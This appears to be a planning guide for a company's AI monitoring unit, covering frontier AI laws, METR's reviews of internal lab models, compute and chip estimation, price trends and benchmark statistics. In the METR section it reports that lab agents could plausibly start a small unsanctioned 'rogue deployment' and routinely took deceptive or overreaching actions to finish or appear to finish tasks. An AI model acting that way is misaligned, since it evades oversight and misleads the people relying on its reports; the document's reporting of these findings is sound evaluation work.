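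SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets a developer meet its reporting duty through a system card. In the September card, Anthropic lists the California act and the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, so before quoting either state act, the unit should confirm on the state's website that it is still in force.

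None of the three requires benchmark scores, so a lab could stop publishing its coding results next year without breaking a rule. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, and the rest of a system card is voluntary. A developer could satisfy the law with a card that gave no coding results, effort setting or scaffold.

The California act still makes some statements more credible. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but does not cover boasts in launch posts. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must also publish an anonymized yearly summary of the incident reports, which will show how common incidents are but not whose models caused them.

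The European rules may give Tarnbrook access to documentation that the public can't get. A company that builds a general-purpose model into its own AI product for the EU market is a "downstream provider", and the AI Act entitles it to documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Signatories to the code have agreed to answer requests for further information, normally within 14 days. If Tarnbrook sells to a hospital in the EU, it should ask its supplier for these documents before the June renewal.

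### The gap between public and internal models

The law requires labs to publish very little about models they use but don't sell. The best evidence on these models comes from METR, which got unusual access to several labs in 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the most recent case, published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that they worked from records and didn't ask to try those models.

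METR compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
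| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, a year brings as much progress as 23 months did before. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions about how hard the tests are, so the third row better shows what the benchmarks can support. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Either Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other labs do.

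Short news items leave out much of this detail. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, and omitted the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

#### What the redactions hide

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

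Readers can therefore judge the index figures but not the private evidence behind the overall estimate of 2. This is awkward for anyone planning a year ahead. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Tarnbrook's staffing plan would depend on that point, which outsiders can't check.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work, and kept control of its own conclusions. It also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. The estimate deserves medium confidence in the claim log because it comes from a competent evaluator who saw the evidence, but nobody else can repeat the analysis.

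#### What the access added

Scores from public models alone could mean that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the scores of internal models rule this out. Including the latest ones raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. That change is small compared with the estimate's uncertainty interval, so "rule out" seems too strong. But the extra scores above the old trend, which only Anthropic had, do make a lasting change more likely than a single jump.

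The access also showed how carefully a lab can word a public statement. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public risk report of August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. The public sentence was defensible, but most readers would have assumed a considerably lower figure. When a lab reports only that a quantity is below a limit, the unit should record the limit and leave the value blank.

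In its September card, Anthropic similarly judged that Mythos 5.1's ability to speed up the company's research was "in line with current trends", which could be true even if the trend is getting steeper.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are worth logging beside the reports themselves. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey was too small and too coarse. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz objects that the November system card still didn't treat that threshold as crossed. Tarnbrook needn't take a side, but it should log the dispute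 and avoid making any of its triggers depend on a lab declaring that its own model has crossed a threshold.

For the staffing plan, the acceleration is better used as a reason not to rely on the older doubling time of seven months for METR's time horizon. Planning for progress twice as fast as the recent trend would count the same progress twice, since the recent doubling time of about 3.6 months already includes models from the faster period.

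#### Four labs at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies in less depth. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR assessed whether agents inside the labs could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

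Tarnbrook will get more from the findings on everyday work, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. Where progress was easy to verify, agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgment. On hard tasks, they routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish, or to appear to have finished. So the maintenance group shouldn't accept an agent's own report that a repair works.

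The terms of access limit what the report can be used for. A company could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central. Tarnbrook therefore can't use the report to choose a supplier, or infer anything from a lab's absence from the next edition. The report was also published late, on 19 May, nine weeks after METR finished the assessment on 16 March.

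*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that labs routinely report internal measures. Until they do, outsiders will see this gap only in occasional snapshots. For each model, the log should record the date when most of the lab's staff could use it, alongside the dates of first public evidence and first purchase, though the staff date will usually be missing.

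### Grading a research claim

Research results are sometimes the first public sign of a model that nobody outside the lab can use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

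*New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. It solved or made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. Counting the 722 manuscripts instead overstates the result, because there are almost two per problem. Even the 9% combines finished proofs with partial ones, since OpenAI counts "solutions or progress". The rate is remarkable for open research problems, but it isn't comparable to another lab's rate on a different list.

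The next step is to grade each result by how far someone can check it. The Xena Project (2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. Lean is a language for writing proofs, and a program rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A sign error in a formal proof would normally cause the check to fail.

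| Grade | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Proof code that the checker accepts | The 45%, or about 325 manuscripts |
| B | A full argument that a named outside specialist has worked through | Any of the others, once that has happened |
| C | A full argument that awaits such a reader | Most of the remaining 400 or so on release day |
| D | A statement without the work behind it | The software migrations in Anthropic's launch post |

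The unit can accept the proof in a grade A result as correct without employing a mathematician. It may still need one to explain what the theorem means and whether anyone had seriously tried to prove it before. A correct proof of a minor lemma is weaker evidence of capability than a proof that specialists had sought for decades.

Three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, and that 0.4% is at best a minimum for the error rate, because nobody could read 722 papers in a day. A single sign error caused all three withdrawals, which suggests that papers in one batch can share mistakes. Tarnbrook should check the list of withdrawals again after three months, and raise or lower each result's grade as specialists work through the papers.

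The release has little direct bearing on Tarnbrook's three decisions, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, unlike old insurance software. The log should still have an entry, with 6 October as the date of first public evidence, "unreleased" as the model's status, and a note to look for the same ability in the next OpenAI model Tarnbrook can buy.

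## Tracking compute, chips and prices

OpenAI's mathematics papers may be an early sign of abilities that later go on sale, but construction sites give longer warning. Before a lab can train a much larger model, somebody has to clear land, apply for permits, bring in power and install chips, and most of this is publicly visible. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November, estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the training run takes further months. The unit can therefore already estimate how much computing power the labs will have in 2027.

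Tarnbrook needs this mainly for the staffing plan, because test results can't show whether the labs have the means to keep a trend going.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Labs rarely publish a model's training compute, so outsiders estimate it from details of the model or from the hardware used to train it. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, explains both methods.

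The first needs the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens in the training text. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, so:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training on the same text twice would double the figure. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those "active" parameters count. If the 200 billion were the active parameters of a trillion-parameter model, using the total would make the estimate five times too high.

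The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the run achieves. If a lab uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), multiplying these figures gives about 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That cluster could have trained the first model in a week, so a cluster's size shows only what a lab could train.

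The methods agree well when a developer publishes all the inputs. For Meta's Llama 2, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the chip-hours and 8.4 × 10²³ from the parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%. Epoch AI prefers the method based on parameters and tokens when it has a choice, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation.

#### How uncertain the inputs are

| Input | Usual problem | Effect on the estimate |
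|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | The developer gives only the total, or nothing | Several-fold |
| Tokens | Repeated passes and later training stages are missing | Several-fold |
| Number of chips | The site is known, but not the share used for this run | Several-fold |
| Peak speed | It depends on the number format | About 2 times |
| Utilisation | Large runs usually achieve 30–50% | 2.3 to 3.9 × 10²⁶ in the example |
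| Duration | Undisclosed | 3 times between 90 days and nine months |

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, which can cause errors in compute estimates. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers and about half as many on 16-bit ones. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which would double the estimate in the example to 6.2 × 10²⁶. Nvidia's data sheets usually quote double these speeds, but those figures apply only to a special case called sparsity.

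Ninety days is probably too short for a flagship model's training run. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), and expects them to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. On that trend, a run in 2026 would last about six months.

Epoch AI grades its confidence in each entry in the database. "Confident" means that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the estimate, with 90% confidence. At the same confidence level, "likely" means a factor of 10 and "speculative" a factor of 31, so the true value behind a speculative estimate of 3.1 × 10²⁶ could be anywhere from 10²⁵ to nearly 10²⁸. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative because it came from second-hand reports.

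#### When the developer discloses nothing

Gaps are normal. The database has training compute for only 38% of its 3,731 models, and utilisation for 63 of them.

One way to estimate a model's unknown compute is to work backwards from its test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute on many benchmarks, and uses the curves to find the compute that would explain the unknown model's scores. It cross-checks the result by leaving out some of the scores. An estimate made this way can't serve as evidence that more compute produces higher scores, because the method assumes it. The database has a column for the estimation method, so the unit can filter these entries out.

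The other remedy is to calculate an upper limit on a run's compute. Epoch AI measures a lab's fleet in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match its peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If OpenAI had used all of it for one 90-day run at 40% utilisation, the run would have reached about 10²⁸ FLOP. But about half of the fleet's computing in 2025 went to serving customers, and in 2024 most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both proportions held, a final run would have received less than a quarter of that total, or under 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the log should record only that limit.

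The published record may lag well behind what labs do. A summary file from Epoch AI lists Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Labs have very likely done larger runs since, which are missing either because the labs kept them private or because the file is out of date.

#### Compute thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. The first invented model would exceed only the European threshold, and the second would exceed both. But with a "likely" grade, the first model's interval runs from 2.4 × 10²⁴ to 2.4 × 10²⁶, which includes both thresholds. An outside estimate often won't settle which rules apply, so Tarnbrook should ask its supplier.

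A fixed compute threshold also does not identify frontier models for long. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that by 2028 about 165 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP and about 81 would exceed 10²⁶ (90% interval 45 to 148). It also projected that the number of models released with training compute within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would stay at 14 to 16. This relative measure is closer to what a monitoring unit means by "frontier".

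### The current series

Epoch AI maintains most of the free data. The growth rates below come from *Trends in AI* and from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and *Our latest work*, except the one for the total chip stock, which comes from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

| Series | Growth | Date of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6) | 5 November 2026 |
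| Cost of frontier training | 3.5 times a year | 5 November 2026 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times a year since 2023 | 5 November 2026 |
| Computing power of chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024, after about 6 times in 2023 | 29 October 2026 |
| Total stock of AI computing power | 3.3 times a year since 2022 | Check at download |
| Power of the largest single site | Doubles every 10 months | 4 September 2026 |
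| Computing power of the largest single site | Doubles every 7 months | 11 June 2026 |
| Labs' spending on compute | Anthropic 4 times a year, OpenAI 3 times | 18 November 2026 |

The rows are quite consistent with each other. If spending on a training run grows by a factor of 3.5 and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, compute should grow by a factor of 5.2, close to the 5 in the first row. The two records for the largest site imply that computing power per watt improves by about 43% a year.

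Training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, while the total stock of AI compute grows by a factor of 3.3. Much of the difference comes from training runs getting 1.4 times longer each year, without which training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.6. Frontier labs have also been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Both sources of growth have limits. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, Epoch AI says the top labs may hold a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend on how fast the world makes chips. The unit should therefore watch chip production, even though no model's score depends on it directly.

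Money could also run short. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment by five large technology companies would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or raise more. In an August study of Anthropic, it concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

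#### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. Five labs used about 6 million of them at the end of 2025:

| Lab | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
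| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's interval is fairly narrow because the company has disclosed its electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Google and Meta are harder to estimate because each owns a huge fleet of chips and doesn't publish how much of it goes to the frontier lab.

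The table is a poor guide to how capable each supplier's models are. Anthropic had perhaps two thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, yet the two companies' best models tied on Artificial Analysis's index the following September. A chip shortage is more likely to affect a customer like Tarnbrook through price and usage limits than through model capability.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips each maker delivers, using company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch AI is most confident in the Nvidia figures, which the company's disclosures support, and least confident in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. The estimates cover delivered chips, which can take weeks or months to install, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the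 second and third quarters of 2026, to about 2 million H100-equivalents, but some of those chips may not be running before 2027.

### From a permit to a number of chips

Epoch AI's data-centre hub covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. Epoch AI's researchers find a site through news, company announcements or satellite images. Then they look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

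Permit applications provide details missing from the images. Backup generators burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-quality permit. The application often lists the number of generators, their capacity and the planned buildings. Generator capacity used to be a good guide to a site's full power, but at the largest sites the generators increasingly cover only part of it, so Epoch AI checks this figure against other evidence.

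Cooling is often the best evidence of what a site is using now. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so the capacity of the cooling units limits how much computing a site can do. At a Google building in Omaha, researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide. Their model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

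A site's cooling capacity can be used to estimate its chip count and cost. Suppose the cooling units can remove 110 megawatts of heat. Computing equipment produces 100 megawatts of that, and power supplies and lighting produce the rest. An H100 uses 700 watts, or about 1,450 including its share of the server and network. Dividing 100 megawatts by 1,450 watts gives about 69,000 chips. At Epoch AI's standard $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, the site would cost about $3.8 billion.

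Epoch AI found that 80% of its power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the true number behind the estimate of 69,000 chips could easily be 49,000 or 97,000. Larger errors also happen, as at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts for one building, which was implausible for its size. The cooling model doesn't work on standard Amazon buildings because they have no obvious fans outside. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

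Some facts don't appear in any image. A cloud company may rent a building to several labs under secret contracts. Companies also change their plans, as Microsoft did when it paused the second phase at Fairwater in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also notes that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so an outsider would struggle to repeat that step. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model, which Tarnbrook doesn't need.

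The hub covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. In September it covered 86 sites and 44% of capacity. Part of any increase in the hub's total comes from Epoch AI finding more sites, so the unit should chart the growth of particular sites instead of the total.

Which site is largest depends on the measure and the page consulted. Epoch AI ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first by power, at 1,037 megawatts, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 first by computing power, at 1.11 million H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI* puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million. The unit should take its figures from the downloaded dataset. The most useful entry for looking ahead may be Meta's Hyperion, which Epoch AI expects to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Given projects of that size, a lack of data centres is unlikely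 to end the growth in compute during Tarnbrook's 2027 plan.

### Why training compute predicts less than it did

Until about 2024, a unit could have followed the frontier fairly well by tracking who had the largest training run. Labs have since found other ways to improve models, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. Generating those attempts takes a lot of compute, which the formula 6 × parameters × tokens leaves out if the token count covers only the original training text. Epoch AI has a separate figure for this later training for only 7% of the models it tracks.

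Labs and customers also use more compute when running the model, which is why GPT-6 Astra's scores depend so much on the effort setting, although the training is the same. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than raw computing power, which rose 2.6 times. Agents also need memory and fast connections between chips, which a count of operations leaves out.

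The leading ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI reports no matching jump in the growth of training compute.

#### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress lets a lab reach the same capability with less training compute. Ho and colleagues, whose method became the basis of the ECI, estimated the rate with a simple equation:

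capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, each trained with a single recipe, and got an average of 0.168. They then found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. A capability that took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach one year would take about 4 × 10²⁴ the next.

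By the same numbers, someone who tracked only compute would have missed about half of the progress in capability. If training compute grows fivefold each year, it contributes 0.168 × ln 5, or 0.27, to capability, and algorithms contribute about 0.30. The sum, 0.57, is close to the 0.55 that Ho and colleagues measured for the whole frontier.

But the estimate of 6 is weak. Llama 2 alone implies a gain of 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range across the three families is 1 (no gain) to 50. Each family had only four models. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that the gain is the same for small and large training runs, which they couldn't test. The claim log should give "about 6, range 1 to 50", and no forecast should depend on the estimate of 6.

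Matching a capability that another lab has already reached may be easier than reaching it first. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues that algorithmic progress is far faster in that case, though a critic in the comments thought even 16 to 26 times a year might be slightly high. This matters to the security team, which worries about downloadable models that trail the leaders by months. Most of the strongest downloadable models come from China, where chips are scarcer. Huawei's data centre at Horinger has an estimated 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. If catching up takes little compute, the chip shortage won't keep open models far behind. Epoch AI's figures for Chinese compute also leave out smuggled chips, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through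 Malaysia.

### The price of a given score

Prices have two advantages over compute as an indicator. They are public, and they combine the effects of better chips, better algorithms and competition in one number that a company can use.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost an average of $0.30 per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

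That 725-fold drop in 18 months is about 80-fold a year, much steeper than the average, probably because the score was new. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level falls 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. The rate also varies by subject, with prices falling 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games.

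Cheaper chips explain little of this. Dividing 13 by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar leaves a factor of almost 9 for everything else, including smaller models, better algorithms and lower profit margins.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study that used Epoch AI's benchmark data, found that prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It cites Erol and colleagues, who found a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 on another. It also cites Cottier and colleagues, who found that the price per token may fall by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Because a budget shouldn't rely on the fastest of these rates, Tarnbrook should plan for a factor of 5 to 13 a year, and less for abilities that have been on sale for years.

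Prices can also mislead. In a reader comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr asked how they accounted for AI companies' losses, since investors may be subsidising the low prices. Conversely, Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, so prices could stop falling for a while even if the technology kept improving.

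Another reader objected that real work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result. Suppose a repair costs Tarnbrook $3 in model fees and $15 for 15 minutes of an engineer's checking. If the fees fall 13-fold, to 23 cents, the total cost falls only 15%, from $18 to $15.23. The staffing plan should therefore apply the price trend only to the fees.

An attacker has much less to check. Exploits for Firefox cost about $1,000 each with GLM 5.3 in October. If that cost fell at the rates seen on the five benchmarks, the same work would cost between $77 and $200 a year later. None of the benchmarks involves writing exploits, so this estimate is rough, but the security team shouldn't count on cost to keep attackers away.

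### What to check monthly and quarterly

Prices and announcements can change in any week, while chip makers report by the quarter and buildings take two years.

| How often | Series | What deserves a closer look |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | The cheapest model that reaches a fixed score on a coding test, chosen in advance | No fall for six months, or a sudden drop |
| Monthly | *The Epoch Brief* or Epoch AI's list of latest work | A revised growth rate, or a new dataset |
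| Monthly | Epoch AI's entries for newly released frontier models | A disclosed training run above 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Quarterly | Chip sales and labs' spending on compute | Growth in quarterly chip sales well below 2.5 times a year |
| Quarterly | The five largest data-centre projects | A pause, or an opening date that moves by more than three months |
| Quarterly | Growth in training compute, run length and algorithmic efficiency | A new estimate outside the old interval |

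The unit needs to check lab fleets only once a year, because the comparable figures are for the end of December. Epoch AI offers nearly all of these series as free downloads. It revises past estimates as it learns more about a site or a chip, so the unit should keep dated copies, as it does for the ECI.

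## Checking a reported score before relying on it

Suppose a salesman tells Tarnbrook in March that his company's new model repairs 76% of the bugs in a 100-task coding benchmark, against 70% for the model Tarnbrook uses now. The supplier contract comes up for renewal in June, so the claim could matter. The unit can check it with five questions, starting with the easiest to answer.

| Question | What to find out | Answer in the example |
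|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | Developer, paid tester or independent group | The new model's developer |
| Which model, effort setting and scaffold? | Exact version, hosting company, safeguards on or off | New model: maximum effort, developer's own scaffold. Old model: not stated |
| How many attempts, and at what cost? | Average or best result, limits on tokens or money | One attempt, cost not stated |
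| Is the comparison like for like? | Same tasks, tools, internet access and scoring | Old model's score copied from a public leaderboard |
| Does the gap exceed the noise? | Number of tasks, standard error | 100 tasks, no error bar |

If the developer ran the test itself, the unit can check how closely the developer's other scores match independent results. Epoch AI, for example, compares developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its controlled runs. A developer whose figures usually match deserves more trust on a test that nobody else has run.

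The model's name doesn't fully identify what the tester used. The International Network notes that one hosting company may accept less text than another or store the parameters at lower precision. The number of attempts also matters, because five tries can raise a 60% success rate to 99%, as in the pass@5 example.

Even specialists can miss that two scores were produced under different conditions. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how the American centre was running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setup, and the centre discovered the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

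A careful tester should be able to answer all five questions. In its guidance, the International Network tells testers to record the model version, host, code version and settings, and to keep full logs. NIST invited procurement specialists as well as engineers to comment on its draft guide to benchmark testing, NIST AI 800-2. If the salesman can't answer the first three questions, the claim should go in the log as low confidence.

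The salesman's claim fails the fourth question because the two scores may come from different scaffolds. Suppose he then makes a proper comparison, with the same scaffold, effort and tasks, and the scores are still 70% and 76%.

### Is six points more than noise?

The 100 tasks are a sample of all the repairs the benchmark's designers might have chosen, and another 100 would give different scores. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 4.6 points for the old model and 4.3 for the new one. If the models had been tested on separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.6² + 4.3²), or about 6.3 points.

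The 95% interval for the 6-point difference therefore runs from −6 to +18 points. Two equally good models would score at least 6 points apart about a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the higher-scoring model is better.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference:

tasks = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the difference / gap²

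Detecting a gap between a model that solves 70% of tasks and one that solves 76% takes about 850 tasks per model, if each model is tested on a separate set. That number gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap and limits false alarms to 5%. The calculation adds the two models' variances (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24, or 0.39), divides by the squared gap (0.06²), and multiplies by 7.85. This multiplier is approximately (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With only 100 tasks per model, a true 6-point lead would reach significance about one time in six.

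#### Comparing task by task

Both models took the same 100 tasks, so the unit can do better by comparing their results on each one. Suppose they came out like this:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 64 | 6 |
| Old model fails | 12 | 18 |

The models got the same result on 82 tasks, so those tasks don't help to choose between them. An easy set of tasks would raise both scores, and that effect cancels out in the difference. The variance falls to 0.18 − 0.06², the standard error to 4.2 points and the number of tasks needed to about 385. Kotawala found a similar reduction on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, where the paired comparison needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions.

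The salesman's evidence is still weak. The new model won 12 of the 18 tasks on which the models differed, but a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven 24% of the time.

This calculation needs the result of each task, which suppliers seldom volunteer. The standard error of a single score can be used instead. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that, on many tests, the paired standard error is about the same as that of a single score. In the example, this substitute gives 4.4 points, close to the 4.2 from the table. As a quick rule, the unit can treat any gap smaller than twice the standard error of a single score as a tie. On SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks and scores near 80%, that means any gap under 3.6 points.

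Anyone who uses a sample-size calculator should check whether its formula is for paired data. Kotawala tried to adapt five common formulas and tools to paired data by multiplying their output by one minus the correlation between the models. Three of the five then gave 515 tasks for a comparison that needed 1,028.

#### Repeating the test

Part of the noise comes from the choice of tasks, and part from the model giving different answers to the same task. Repeated attempts reduce only the second part. Wang shows the effect on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, for models that score about 50%:

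| Method | Smallest gap that counts as significant |
|---|---|
| Separate comparison, one attempt | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, many attempts averaged | 8 points |
| Task-by-task comparison, one attempt | 8 points |
| Task-by-task comparison, many attempts averaged | 2–4 points |

Long agent tasks may benefit less, given how often a model's attempts at the same METR task all succeeded or all failed.

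Some published error bars show only the spread between runs on the same questions. NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the guidance document NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. NIST found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Enough repeated runs could prove that the new model is better on these 100 bugs without showing that it is better at repairing bugs in general. Tarnbrook needs generalized accuracy, because its own bugs aren't in the test.

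NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty. The model gives narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but requires extra assumptions. A small unit can manage with paired differences instead.

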